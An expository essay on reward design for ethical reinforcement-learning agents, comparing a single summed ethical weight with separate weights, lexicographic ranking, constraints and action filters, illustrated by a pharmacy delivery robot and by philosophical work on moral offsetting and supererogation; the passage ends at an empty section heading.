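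Instead of computing a hull, the researchers trained the agents with a weight of 10, which they took to be more than enough, and used the result as a model of ethical behaviour. They then trained them again with a weight of 0 and calculated, for each agent, the weight at which the two outcomes would be equally good. The calculation for one of the efficient agents was

−164.65 + 15.33w_e = −125.33 − 0.28w_e,

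which gives a weight of about 2.5. The other efficient agent needed only about 2.1, and the three inefficient ones did better on their own task when everyone behaved ethically, so they needed no persuasion. The researchers rounded the largest weight up to 2.6 and trained the agents a third time. If the agents had still behaved unethically, the algorithm would have raised the weight and tried again.

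| w_e | First efficient agent: V_0 | Its ethical value | Second efficient agent: V_0 | Its ethical value | Runs in which all five survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −92.82 | −0.53 | −125.33 | −0.28 | 0% |
| 2.6 | −124.56 | 20.93 | −138.02 | 15.95 | 100% |
| 10 | −137.98 | 20.92 | −164.65 | 15.33 | 100% |

With a weight of 2.6, the efficient agents behaved at least as ethically as with a weight of 10, and all five agents did better on their own task. This supports the case for a small weight. In theory, both weights should have led to equally good results, so the difference probably comes from imperfect learning at the higher weight.

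The guarantee doesn't hold in the larger game, because neural networks may settle on policies that aren't the best available. The smallest weight that works may therefore not be 2.6, and another training method might not produce ethical agents with that weight. The researchers tested no weights between 0 and 2.6. Their calculation also compares everyone donating with nobody donating, but an agent may be most tempted to stop while the others continue. The third round of training is better evidence than the calculation because each agent was free to stop donating during it.

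In *Designing ethical environments using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues change both parts of the procedure. They obtain the model of ethical behaviour from a deep-learning method that ranks the ethical reward above the individual one, so they don't have to guess a large enough weight. They then find the smallest weight by binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of candidates. They give up the theoretical guarantee here too.

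The two rewards are also harder to tell apart in this newer work. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues define a single ethical reward, which is 0.7 for a donation and −1 for an unjustified withdrawal. They report one ethical value for each agent, so they had to count the violations separately, and they found none in 1,000 test runs with a weight of 2.6.

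## What goes wrong when penalties and praise share one total

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues split the ethical reward into a normative part, R_N, and an evaluative part, R_E, to keep an agent from breaking norms in pursuit of praise. But the definition that introduces the two parts also adds them together, and every later step, from the convex hull to the final training run, uses the sum. The agent therefore never receives them separately. If each good deed adds 1 and each violation subtracts 1, the agent receives 2 both for two good deeds and for three good deeds and a violation.

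The method can still protect norms, but only if an ethical policy exists, as the method assumes. If one policy has both the highest V_N and the highest V_E, a policy with a lower V_N can't offset the difference with a higher V_E, so a large enough weight rules it out.

This argument would also hold if the designer had written a single moral reward with the same numbers. Dividing the reward into normative and evaluative parts lets the designer define an ethical policy and check for one, but it doesn't change what the agent learns.

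### A robot that breaks a norm to do more good

Suppose a pharmacy has a delivery robot. Three elderly people who live beyond a school can't get to the shop, and taking them their orders for free is admirable but not required. The quick route crosses the school playground, which a norm forbids during breaks. The way round is so long that the robot has time for only one free delivery. It can follow one of three policies:

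| Policy | What the robot does | V_0 | V_N | V_E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Obeys the norm and makes only paid deliveries | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B | Crosses the playground and makes three free deliveries | 8 | −1 | 3 | 8 + 2w_e |
| C | Goes round and makes one free delivery | 7 | 0 | 1 | 7 + w_e |

Only B reaches the highest V_E, which is 3, but B doesn't reach the highest V_N, which is 0. No policy maximises both, so the researchers' assumption fails.

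B scores higher than A when 8 + 2w_e is more than 10, that is, when w_e is above 1. It scores higher than C at every weight. With a weight of 0.5, the robot obeys the norm and does nothing extra. If the designer raises the weight to 2, hoping for better behaviour, the robot starts driving through the playground. Raising the weight further only increases B's lead.

The researchers' algorithm wouldn't warn the designer, because it never checks that an ethical policy exists. It would find A and B on the convex hull and choose B as the "ethical" policy, since B has the highest sum of V_N and V_E. It would then return a weight just above 1, at which the robot begins to break the norm. C, which many designers would probably prefer, isn't on the hull, so no weight would make the robot learn it.

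This doesn't refute the theorem, which states its assumption explicitly. A designer can test the assumption by calculating the highest V_N and the highest V_E separately. If the algorithm's policy falls short of either maximum, no ethical policy exists. Here B's V_N is −1, below the maximum of 0.

Violations that let an agent do more good are probably common outside small games, because rules about speed, access and permission often slow down people trying to help.

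### Optional good deeds become compulsory

Now suppose the school puts up a fence, so that B is no longer possible. C has the highest V_N and the highest V_E of the remaining policies, and the robot learns C if the weight is above 3. The guarantee now holds, but the robot makes the free delivery every time.

If the robot lost 300 points for making the free delivery instead of 3, the algorithm would raise the weight to just over 300 and the robot would still make the delivery. The same would happen with any finite loss, so under this method the robot could never decline a good deed because it requires too great a sacrifice, as a person may.

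The robot would behave the same way if the designer made the free delivery a duty, replacing the reward with a penalty of 1 for not making the delivery. A would become (10, −1, 0) and C would become (7, 0, 0), and the robot would again switch from A to C at a weight of 3.

The researchers reply that the guarantee needs such a strict definition, much as game theory needs the assumption that rational agents always maximise their utility. This is only partly convincing. A guarantee of the most praiseworthy behaviour needs a definition that demands it, but a guarantee about norms doesn't. If the designer leaves out R_E, a large enough weight always secures the highest V_N in a finite environment, because some policy must reach it. In the example without the fence, leaving out R_E would make the totals 10 for A, 8 − w_e for B and 7 for C. The robot would choose A at every weight, so it would do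 nothing admirable but would stay out of the playground.

They also pointed out that an agent in their environment remains free to behave ethically or not. This is true in that nothing blocks unethical actions, as a filter would. But an agent that has learned the best policy has no reason to deviate from it.

A designer could restore some choice by using a lower weight. Suppose the robot can do two favours, each with an evaluative reward of 1. The first would lose it 1 point on its task, and the second would lose it 8. With a weight of 4, the robot does the first and skips the second, as a considerate person might. But the same weight applies to the norms, so if a violation carries a penalty of 1 and gains the robot 5 points on its task, the robot will commit it. To prevent this, the designer needs a weight above 5, and at that weight the robot also has to do every favour that loses it 5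 points or less. With one weight, the designer can't enforce the norms more strictly without also requiring more good deeds.

### Does a machine need optional good deeds?

Perhaps it doesn't matter if good deeds are compulsory for a machine. Good deeds are optional for people largely because people have lives of their own, which morality shouldn't take over. Scheutz and Arnold (2016), in *Feats without Heroes*, question whether a robot can ever go "above and beyond". They imagine a robot repairing a road when a child runs in front of a car. A human worker who risked her life to stop the car would be a hero. But the robot may have no relationships and no stake in its own survival, so any action that helps the child, even removing one of its own limbs to use as a tool, could simply be the correct one.

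A definition in *Accounting for Context* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It describes jumping into a stormy sea to save a drowning person as going beyond what we can reasonably expect from anyone, but we could reasonably expect this of a rescue drone.

If Scheutz and Arnold are right, the pharmacy's designer should perhaps write the free delivery as a norm and treat policy A as a failure. Selmer Bringsjord, by contrast, considers an ethics of obligations inadequate for robots. Scheutz and Arnold mention a possible argument for restraint, that extraordinary feats could lead people to expect too much of robots or defer to them too readily, but they consider this a secondary problem. They also note that a robot might have to discourage people from copying it, for example when it jumps onto a subway track to rescue someone.

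A better reason for limits is that the harm falls on somebody else. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) discusses search-and-rescue agents that are told to save one victim and come across others. The agents should be able to help the others, but not necessarily if doing so would compromise commitments they have already accepted.

The pharmacy robot's commitments are to its paying customers. The 3 points it loses under policy C may represent medicine that reaches those customers late, and they never volunteered to wait. A courier who helps a neighbour during her lunch break gives up her own time, but when the robot makes the same trip, its customers make the sacrifice.

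One of Scheutz and Arnold's examples involves a loss of this kind. A domestic robot can sit all night with a severely depressed owner, but this will damage its battery. They suggest that the robot needs to protect itself only for the sake of good that a replacement couldn't quickly do. So even if a machine has no welfare to protect, there can be good reasons to limit what it gives away. The owner and the customers should have a say in those limits. They have no say if an algorithm keeps raising the weight until the machine does the good deed, however much they lose.

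### What the total hides

The same ethical value can describe very different conduct. A robot may score 0 because it did its job without incident, or because it committed five violations and did five favours. The designer would recall only the second robot. If the value falls from 2 to 1, the robot may have done one favour fewer or broken one more norm. In the playground example, the ethical value rises from 0 to 2 when the robot switches from A to B, so a designer watching the training graph would see an improvement.

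Reporting penalties and praise separately can solve this part of the problem. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues listed both parts of each ethical value in their 2021 table, but their training graph shows only the total. With separate records, the designer could see what the agent has learned, but the records wouldn't change what it learned.

The relative scale of the two rewards determines how much praise it takes to offset a penalty. The ethical weight multiplies both rewards by the same amount, so it can't correct their relative scale. The researchers call the two "equally important". In the pharmacy example, simply adding them means that one free delivery makes up for one trip across the playground, but only because the designer used 1 for both.

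Different penalties for crossing the playground produce different behaviour:

| Penalty | A is best when w_e is | B is best when w_e is | C is best when w_e is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1 | Above 1 | Never |
| 2.1 | Below 2.22 | Between 2.22 and 10 | Above 10 |
| 3 | Below 3 | Never | Above 3 |

With a penalty of 3, the robot obeys the norm at every weight. Dividing the reward for free deliveries by three also stops the violation, although the robot then chooses C only at weights above 9. But neither is a permanent solution. If three more people beyond the school need free deliveries and the robot can reach all six by crossing the playground, B's V_E rises to 6 and a penalty of 3 is no longer enough. So the designer has to know how much good a violation makes possible before choosing the penalty.

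In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) consider agents that are unsure which moral theory is correct, and ask how to reach a principled trade-off between competing reward functions that have no common scale. R_N and R_E also lack a common scale, even though they come from a single designer.

### When breaking a norm may be right

Someone might argue that the robot should choose B, since most people would want it to take the short cut if the three customers had run out of insulin and the playground were almost empty. *Accounting for Context* gives the example of an ambulance that needs to enter a park where a rule forbids it. The people who wrote the rule didn't anticipate the emergency, and the driver ought to realise this and break it. An agent that puts the rule above every good deed would stay outside, while an agent with one total can go in if the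 good is large enough. This is the best argument for adding the rewards.

Philosophers call a related trade moral offsetting. Foerster, in *Moral Offsetting*, describes Jeff, who starts eating meat but gives an additional $200 a year to animal charities. By Jeff's calculation, the donation prevents as much harm as his meat causes. Askell (2016), in *Can we offset immorality?*, presents the argument for such trades. You can refuse a steak, eat it and donate $50 to an effective animal charity, or eat it and donate nothing. If the steak does 10 units of harm and the donation does 50 units of good, eating and donating has at least as good an outcome as refusing. So it seems that if refusing is permissible, eating and donating is too.

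There is also a fourth possibility, which is to donate and not eat the steak. An agent that maximises reward compares all four. Suppose the steak is worth 30 to the agent's individual reward, the donation costs it 45, and the ethical weight is 1:

- neither: 0
- steak only: 30 − 10 = 20
- donation only: −45 + 50 = 5
- both: 30 − 10 − 45 + 50 = 25

The steak adds 20 whether or not the agent donates, so the donation has no effect on the decision to eat it. The agent eats the steak and donates, which looks like Jeff's offsetting, but if the weight rises above 3, it gives up the steak and still donates. An agent that adds up its rewards therefore doesn't use a good deed to excuse an unrelated violation. The good deed affects its decision to commit the violation only if the violation makes the deed possible or easier.

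The designer can still reintroduce offsetting when judging the agent. Foerster describes global satisficing consequentialism, which permits everything a person does if their life as a whole does enough good, and finds that it allows offsetting. A designer who approves any robot with an ethical value of at least 1 uses much the same standard, and would approve one that made ten free deliveries and crossed the playground nine times just to save time. Kantian ethics arguably rules offsetting out, because a good action doesn't change how a different action treated someone. A designer who agrees would require V_N to be zero.

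One of Foerster's conditions for offsetting is that the good deed must be possible without the bad one. He contrasts Jeff's case with one where someone is blocking the only path to five people in danger, and you have to step on his foot to reach them. Stepping on his foot to save them is permissible, but it is "importantly different" from what Jeff does, because Jeff could have donated without eating meat.

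This condition is close to the assumption that an ethical policy exists. If the agent can do just as much good without the violation, a high enough weight will prevent the violation. If it can't, as in the playground example, the designer has to judge whether the additional good justifies the violation. A single total replaces this judgement with arithmetic, so even at a high weight, the robot breaks the norm whenever the additional praise is worth more than the penalty.

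Work on offsetting suggests that adding up praise and penalties isn't enough. Foerster mentions that a good deed might have to be supported by reasons two or three times as strong as the reasons against the bad one, which a designer can allow for by multiplying the penalty. He also mentions that the good deed might have to concern the same subject as the bad one. *Offsetting Harm* (Deigan 2021) considers people who add to a harm but also reduce that same harm by at least as much, and notes that this often seems permissible. A sum can't require the subjects to match, because any point of praise cancels any point of penalty. Praise for free deliveries to the elderly would cancel a penalty for endangering children in a playground, even though the deliveries do nothing for the children's safety.

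When a good deed undoes the harm the agent caused, the designer may not need an evaluative reward for it. *Carbon Offsetting* (2022) quotes John Broome's argument that people who remove as much greenhouse gas as they emit do no harm by their emissions, and therefore no injustice. If he is right, the norm should forbid net emissions. An agent that removed as much as it emitted would then not violate the norm, so its V_N would be 0 and praise would have no violation to cancel.

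Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity distinguish offsetting emissions by "sequestering", which takes greenhouse gas out of the air, from offsetting them by "forestalling", which prevents other emissions. They argue that sequestering often makes it permissible to impose a risk on others, while forestalling typically doesn't. Berkey is sceptical in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* and proposes a different account.

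Some wrongs may be impossible to offset. A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre gives assault as an example, because people shouldn't give themselves any kind of permission to commit it. Throwing rubbish at a passer-by comes close to assault, but in the civility game the reward for one trip to the bin exactly equals the penalty for hitting someone.

A talk at the University of Oxford's *Moral Philosophy Seminar* (2022) defended a more permissive view, suggesting that giving more to charity might make more Sunday drives permissible, even if the charity does nothing to offset carbon emissions. But such giving might not justify breaking a duty owed to a particular person. The view also seems to depend on how much welfare the helper gives up. If the robot has no welfare to give up, it can't gain this kind of permission, however many free deliveries it makes.

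In a case like the ambulance's, *Accounting for Context* treats the circumstances as a reason to have less confidence in the rule, rather than as a benefit that outweighs the violation. A designer can do something similar by writing an exception for emergencies into the norm, so that V_N stays at zero when the ambulance enters the park.

An exception to a norm works only if the designer foresees the emergency. When penalties and rewards share one total, an ambulance robot could learn to enter the park even if nobody foresaw the conflict, but only if the designer had already assigned an evaluative reward for saving patients.

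## Ranking, constraining or weighting the two separately

The pharmacy robot drove through the playground because one weight multiplied both its penalties and its praise. A designer can avoid this by giving each reward its own weight, by ranking one above the other, or by excluding violations from the trade-off. We can test these options on the three policies from that example. Their values (V_0, V_N, V_E) are (10, 0, 0) for policy A (paid deliveries only), (8, −1, 3) for policy B (three free deliveries across the playground), and (7, 0, 1) for policy C (one free delivery by the long way round).

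| Method | Policy it picks |
|---|---|
| Separate weights for penalties and praise | A, B or C, depending on the weights |
| Norms first, then praise, then the task | C |
| Norms first, then a weighted sum of task and praise | A or C, depending on w_E |
| The best task performance without violations | A |
| A filter that removes forbidden actions | A, or C if the robot gets enough reward for praise |

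### Two weights instead of one

With separate weights, the agent's reward is R_0 + w_N·R_N + w_E·R_E. Policy A is worth 10, B is worth 8 − w_N + 3w_E, and C is worth 7 + w_E. C beats A when w_E is above 3, and it beats B when w_N is above 1 + 2w_E. If w_E is 4 and w_N is 10, the totals for A, B and C are 10, 10 and 11, so the robot chooses C and makes one free delivery without entering the playground.

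Separate weights let the designer enforce norms more strictly without demanding more good deeds. Suppose a robot would lose 1 point by doing one favour and 8 by doing another, and would gain 10 by breaking a norm. Before weighting, each favour earns praise of 1 and the violation carries a penalty of 1. If w_E is 4 and w_N is 11, the robot does the first favour, skips the second and obeys the norm. A single weight would have to be above 10 to prevent the violation, and the robot would then do both favours.

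But, as with a single total, the designer must know how much an agent could gain from a violation, because w_N times the loss in V_N must exceed the gain on the task plus w_E times the extra praise. If w_E is 4, doubling B's free deliveries to six raises the lower bound on w_N from 9 to 21.

The required weight grows much larger when praise can continue forever. Suppose a robot permanently lends its spare battery to a charity and earns 1 at every step from then on. With a discount factor of 0.99, this is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Without the battery, however, the robot will fail in a duty to cover for another robot, for a penalty of 1. Ignoring the task reward, the weight needed to prevent the loan depends on when the duty falls due and how likely it is to arise:

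| When the duty arises | Loss in V_N | w_N must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1 | 100w_E |
| In 200 steps | 0.134 | 746w_E |
| In 200 steps, with a 1% chance | 0.00134 | About 74,600w_E |

Delay matters here because the robot starts earning praise before it breaks the norm. If it had to break the norm first, discounting would shrink the penalty and the praise by the same factor, and the first bound would still apply.

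In a finite environment, some w_N is always large enough, for the same reason that a large enough w_e secures the highest ethical value when an ethical policy exists. But a penalty of tens of thousands that occurs once in a hundred attempts makes the agent's estimates fluctuate, so differences of a point or two on the task become hard to learn.

The number of weights also grows with the number of moral values if each value has its own penalties and praise. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) presents principles and algorithms for aligning an agent with several moral values at once.

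Another option is to transform V_N and V_E before adding them. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, describe a curve that magnifies losses and gives diminishing returns on gains. One such curve is f(x) = 1 − e^(−x), which turns a V_N of −1 into −1.72, a V_E of 1 into 0.63 and a V_E of 3 into 0.95. B's moral total is then −0.77 and C's is 0.63. Since f never reaches 1, no value of V_E can offset the −1.72 for the trip across the playground.

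This protection disappears if the designer applies the curve to each reward instead of to the totals. Ignoring discounting, six free deliveries then earn about 3.8, which outweighs 1.72. Smith and colleagues found that an agent with a cautious trade-off solved a toy problem involving breakable bottles faster than one that first secured a set level of safety. They also list calibrating competing objectives as an unsolved problem, and using a curve doesn't solve it.

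### Norms first, praise second, task last

A lexicographic order ranks policies as a dictionary orders words, using each criterion only to break ties on the ones before it. The designer first keeps A and C, which have the highest V_N, then chooses C because it has the higher V_E. The task would matter only if policies were also tied on V_E.

The sizes of the penalties and rewards no longer have to be comparable. B loses whether it makes three free deliveries or three thousand. The order also selects a policy when none has both the highest V_N and the highest V_E, as in this example, where adding the two rewards led the robot to break the norm. But the free delivery becomes compulsory again, since the robot would choose C even if its V_0 were −290.

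*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives algorithms for learning under such an order. One extends Q-learning by keeping a separate table of estimates for each reward. To choose an action, the agent first discards every action whose estimate for norms is clearly below the best. It does the same with the remaining actions for praise, then for the task, and picks at random from what is left. As in ordinary Q-learning, it also sometimes tries a random action.

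The update also has to follow the order. Suppose the robot can turn left or right outside the pharmacy. Turning left leads to the school gate, where it can cross the playground for praise of 3 or go home for none. Turning right leads to one customer, for praise of 1. Neither turn breaks a norm, and the robot can avoid a violation after either, so the two turns tie on norms.

Ordinary Q-learning would value the left turn by the best praise available at the gate. With a discount factor of 0.9, that gives 2.7 for left and 0.9 for right. The robot would turn left, refuse to cross the playground because of the norm, and go home without helping anyone. Lexicographic Q-learning counts only the future actions that remain after the comparison on norms. It therefore values the left turn at 0, and the robot turns right.

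Because the estimates are never exact, the agent treats two actions as tied if their estimated values differ by no more than a small tolerance, τ. Skalse and colleagues prove that the agent learns a lexicographically best policy if the environment is finite, the rewards are bounded, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rates and discount factors meet standard conditions. The tolerance must also be smaller than any difference between two actions' true values. They presumably mean any nonzero difference, since the literal condition would rule out exact ties, the only cases in which a lower objective matters. They concede that a designer generally can't know this limit in advance.

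Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards*, rank avoiding harm above doing good. Each step can promote or demote a moral value. Promoting a positive value, such as generosity, counts as doing good, and promoting a negative one, such as greed, counts as causing harm. Demoting a value undoes good or repairs harm the agent caused earlier.

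The agent first minimises the harm it causes, minus most of the harm it repairs. They illustrate this with three policies. If repaired harm counts for 90%, the results are:

| Policy | Harm caused | Harm repaired | Net harm | Good caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Green | 2 | 1 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Red | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Blue ranks best and red worst, although red does the most good. With full credit for repairs, blue and green would tie on harm, and an agent could cause damage and clean it up without any loss. Discounting repairs is therefore a neat way to deter the walker from dropping rubbish in order to bin it again.

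The method has no separate reward for the agent's task, so a pharmacy would have to add one as a third level. It also doesn't address harm that the agent didn't cause, which it leaves to later work. If someone is blocking the only path to five people in danger, the agent will let the five die rather than step on that person's foot, unless the designer counts their deaths as harm the agent has caused.

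### When a tiny risk outweighs everything else

V_N is an average over all possible outcomes, so even a small chance of a violation lowers it. Suppose the long way round includes a busy junction where the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking a traffic rule, with a penalty of 1. C's V_N is now −0.000001, while A's is still 0. A strict order therefore picks A, even if C would bring medicine to a thousand people, and the self-driving car stayed in its garage for the same reason.

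One remedy is slack, which lets a policy pass the first stage if its V_N is within a fixed distance of the best. With a slack of 0.001, C passes and B still fails. But the agent can also use the slack for trivial gains, such as a short cut that saves only a second and has a 0.09% chance of a violation.

Weights handle small risks better than slack does in this respect. With a w_N of 1,000, the risk at the junction subtracts 0.001 points from the robot's score and the risk on the short cut subtracts 0.9. The robot accepts the first risk to make a delivery and rejects the second unless the time saved is worth 0.9 points. Under slack, both risks count as zero, while a risk just over the limit is decisive.

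The tolerance in lexicographic Q-learning is also a kind of slack, but it applies to each decision separately. Skalse and colleagues prove that the total loss on the highest objective is eventually at most τ/(1 − γ). With a tolerance τ of 0.01 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, this bound is 1, the same as the loss from a violation that is sure to happen. To guarantee a total loss below 0.001, the designer needs a tolerance below 0.00001.

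Instead of slack, the designer can set a fixed threshold above which the agent treats all values of V_N as equally good. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* used a thresholded ranking in Pac-Man and obtained the same best policy as with a weighted sum. Later work on the approach includes *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A threshold requires the designer to know what is achievable. If every route has at least a 10% risk, no policy reaches a threshold of −0.001, and the agent returns to a strict ranking in which the slightest difference in risk decides. Slack still works in this case because it is measured from the best available policy.

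Ranking is harder to apply in larger environments. Schiehl (2023), in *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ranked norms first in Pac-Man. The agents complied and won most of their test games in a simplified version, but did less well in a more complex one. Ranking depends on recognising when actions are nearly tied, so errors in the agents' value estimates may be part of the reason.

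### Leaving good deeds optional

A designer can protect the norms without making every good deed compulsory by ranking V_N first and then maximising V_0 + w_E·V_E. Only A and C pass the first stage, so the robot never chooses B. It chooses A if w_E is below 3 and C if w_E is above 3. If the free delivery lost 300 points, the robot would decline it at any w_E below 300.

Of the methods in the table, this one comes closest to the distinction between required and admirable actions. The robot may skip a good deed that is too burdensome, but it may never break a norm for that reason. The method also ranks only two objectives, so the bound on losses from the tolerance covers both, whereas with three it would cover only the top two.

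The designer still has to set w_E, and the robot isn't free to choose in the way a person is. If w_E is 4, the robot makes every free delivery that loses less than 4 points and none that loses more.

Like the single total, this weighted sum can lead the robot to never choose a moderate policy. Suppose we add policy D, in which the robot works overtime and makes all three free deliveries by the long way round, with values of (4, 0, 3). The robot then prefers A when w_E is below 2 and D when w_E is above 2. It never chooses C, so it helps either nobody or everybody.

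Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, describe filling such gaps by picking a policy at random at the start of each run. If the robot followed A on two days out of three and D on the third, its average values would be (8, 0, 1), which is better than C on the task and equal to it on praise.

An average may not satisfy the people involved, though. In one of Deschamps and colleagues' examples, a delivery company has two large clients. A policy that serves one of them at random on each run is fair on average, but the other client gets no deliveries on that run.

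### Constraints and filters

A constrained method maximises one value while keeping another within a limit. If the designer asks for the highest V_0 with a V_N of at least 0, the robot picks A, because nothing rewards it for free deliveries. Requiring a V_E of at least 1 makes the robot pick C, but it also turns the free delivery into a duty. Requiring an average V_E of 0.5 lets the robot alternate between A and C, like a person who has a duty to give to charity but not on any particular day.

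In 2022 the designers of the civility game wrote that constrained methods can't express an ordering between objectives like theirs. Skalse and colleagues partly support this, noting that ranking two rewards generally gives different results from maximising one under a constraint on the other. They add that the constrained methods they compare require prior knowledge of how safe the agent can be. For example, if the designer sets the limit on V_N at −0.5 when 0 is achievable, the agent may let V_N fall to −0.5.

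However, a designer can build the order from several constrained problems:

1. Find the highest V_N, which is 0.
2. Find the highest V_E among policies with a V_N of at least 0, which is 1.
3. Find the highest V_0 among policies that reach both levels, which leads to C.

A second family of algorithms by Skalse and colleagues works on this principle. It raises the weight of a higher objective while the agent falls short of the level already found for it, and lowers the weight when the agent exceeds that level. The agent learns the objectives at different speeds, so it doesn't have to finish one step before starting the next.

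If an ethical policy exists, as the civility researchers assume, the designer can find the highest V_N and the highest V_E separately, then use both as limits in one final problem. Their claim therefore holds for a single constraint with a guessed limit, but not for constrained methods in general.

A constraint may also rule out every policy. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, raise this problem with Ethically Compliant Autonomous Systems, a framework that maximises expected reward subject to a moral principle. They discuss Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. He has a 16% chance of surviving if he waits, but Carla may die if he steals. A constraint against both stealing and risking a life rules out all his options.

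Kolker and colleagues instead look for the policy that people are least likely to have grounds to regret. An outcome counts against a policy if it violates a moral principle that another policy could have respected and was less likely to violate. With a principle of minimising deaths and one against stealing, waiting scores 0.84 because Hal probably dies, and stealing scores 1 because the theft is certain. The lower score is better, so Hal should wait. The method always gives an answer, but here it counts a theft as heavily as a death. Ranking the two principles, which the method allows, can avoid this.

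A filter removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. Neufeld's normative supervisor began as such a filter and later issued penalties during training. If every action breaks some norm, the supervisor scores how much of the norm system each action violates and recommends the one that violates the least.

In the pharmacy example, the filter stops the robot from entering the playground, which rules out B. The robot then chooses A if it has only a task reward, or C if it also has an evaluative reward with a weight above 3. The filter has the important advantage of working while the agent is still learning, whereas Skalse and colleagues promise compliance only for the policy that their agents eventually learn.

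But a filter that checks one action at a time can let an agent reach a state where it must break a norm. Suppose a service road leads only to the playground, and another norm forbids the robot to block the road. Turning into the road breaks no norm, so the filter permits it. If a school break begins while the robot is on the road, it has to break one norm or the other. An agent that had learned V_N would avoid the road, because its estimates include later violations. Other researchers use filters called shields, which also block moves into unsafe states, but building a shield requires a simplified model of the environment.

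### A promise, a rescue and a kidney

All these methods except the filter compare policies by a total or a ranking. An argument from the philosopher Frances Kamm's *Supererogation and Obligation* (1985) suggests that neither can express what morality permits. Daniel Muñoz examines the argument in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*.

You have promised to meet a friend for lunch. You could instead save a stranger's life by giving up a kidney, or you could do nothing. Three judgements seem right when you compare the options in pairs:

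- You may do nothing instead of giving up the kidney, because the sacrifice is so large.
- You may give up the kidney instead of keeping the promise, because a life is at stake.
- You may not do nothing instead of keeping the promise.

Personal cost can therefore override the admirable act, and the admirable act can override the duty, but your own interests can't override the duty.

Suppose each option has a total score, and you may choose one option over another only if it scores at least as high. By the first judgement, doing nothing scores at least as high as the rescue. By the second, the rescue scores at least as high as the promise. Doing nothing must then score at least as high as the promise, which contradicts the third judgement. A lexicographic order fails for the same reason, because if one option ranks at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, the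 first ranks at least as high as the third.

Slack gives the right judgement in all three cases only if the rescue scores lower than keeping the lunch promise. Suppose keeping the promise scores 2, the rescue 1 and doing nothing 0, and an option is permitted if it scores within 1.5 of the alternative. All three judgements then come out right. But the rescue should score higher than the promise, and in that case any slack that excuses you from the rescue also excuses you from keeping the promise.

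An agent with a single total can still behave acceptably. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and no slack, it keeps the promise whenever it can and otherwise performs the rescue, and both choices are permissible. The scores are misleading only if someone uses them to judge other choices, because anyone who did so would wrongly condemn a person for keeping their kidney when no promise was involved. Kamm's argument is therefore a stronger objection to using a total as a test of wrongdoing than to using one for training.

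Some philosophers reply that reasons do two different jobs. A reason can require an action, so that it is wrong to ignore, or it can merely justify one, so that the action is permissible despite reasons against it. Joshua Gert is known for this distinction. On this view, you may choose an option if the justification for it is at least as strong as the requirement to choose the alternative. The following strengths fit Kamm's case:

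| Option | Strength as a requirement | Strength as a justification |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | 5 | 5 |
| Give up the kidney | 2 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 3 |

The justification for doing nothing outweighs the rescue (3 against 2) but not the promise (3 against 5). The justification for the rescue outweighs the promise (10 against 5).

Muñoz shows that this kind of answer fails when we add an option from Horton's case. Suppose you would now sacrifice both arms whether you saved one person or two. You may still do nothing instead of saving both, so the requirement to save both can be at most 3. But saving only one has a justification of 10, so the view permits you to let the second person die for no reason. Different numbers wouldn't help, because saving one needs enough justification to override the promise, and that is always more than the requirement to save both. According to Muñoz,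 Kamm's own later answer and one by Alfred Archer both have this problem.

Douglas Portmore's 2011 view, which he has since changed, separates moral reasons from non-moral ones, such as the wish to keep your arms. An action is obligatory only if the moral reasons for it outweigh all the reasons, moral and non-moral, for each alternative. But if the wish to keep your arms adds a fixed weight to doing nothing, and that weight is enough to stop the rescue from being obligatory, it also stops the promise from being obligatory, because the moral reasons for the promise are weaker.

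Muñoz argues that the mistake is to give personal cost a fixed weight. Keeping the promise wouldn't cost you your arms, so the wish to keep them is no excuse for missing lunch. Cost should count only when one option costs you more than the other. In his numbers for Horton's case, the reasons for doing nothing, saving one and saving both have strengths of 1, 5 and 10, and avoiding the sacrifice adds 10. If we give the promise a strength of 2, every judgement comes out right:

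| Option | Alternative | Support for the option | Reasons for the alternative | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Save one | 1 + 10 | 5 | Yes |
| Do nothing | Save both | 1 + 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Do nothing | Keep the promise | 1 | 2 | No |
| Save one | Keep the promise | 5 | 2 | Yes |
| Save one | Save both | 5 | 10 | No |
| Keep the promise | Save both | 2 + 10 | 10 | Yes |

Dale Dorsey describes a case that requires a further rule. You could beat up a stranger, Roy, and spend his money on a car for yourself or on saving ten lives. Dorsey thinks you may rob Roy to save the ten, and may buy a car instead of giving to charity, but may not rob Roy to buy a car. Leaving Roy alone does involve a sacrifice here, because you give up the car. Muñoz cites Hurka and Shubert's view that people may put their own interests first unless doing so would violate someone's rights. A designer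 who ranks norms above the task already follows a similar rule, although a strict ranking would also forbid robbing Roy to save the ten.

Comparing options in pairs is awkward for Q-learning, which needs one number, or one ranked list, for each action. A designer could instead compute the values of many policies first and compare them afterwards. Suppose the pharmacy rules out B because it breaks a norm, gives each free delivery a strength of 2, and counts the 3 points that C loses on the task in favour of A. Then A is permitted because 3 is more than 2, and C is permitted because it does more good. The pharmacy's customers could choose between them, which they couldn't do if the method returned only a single best policy. Algorithms that compute a set of policies exist, but Deschamps and colleagues warn that the full set of undominated policies can be prohibitively large.

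## Training results and how to test whether an agent keeps the two apart

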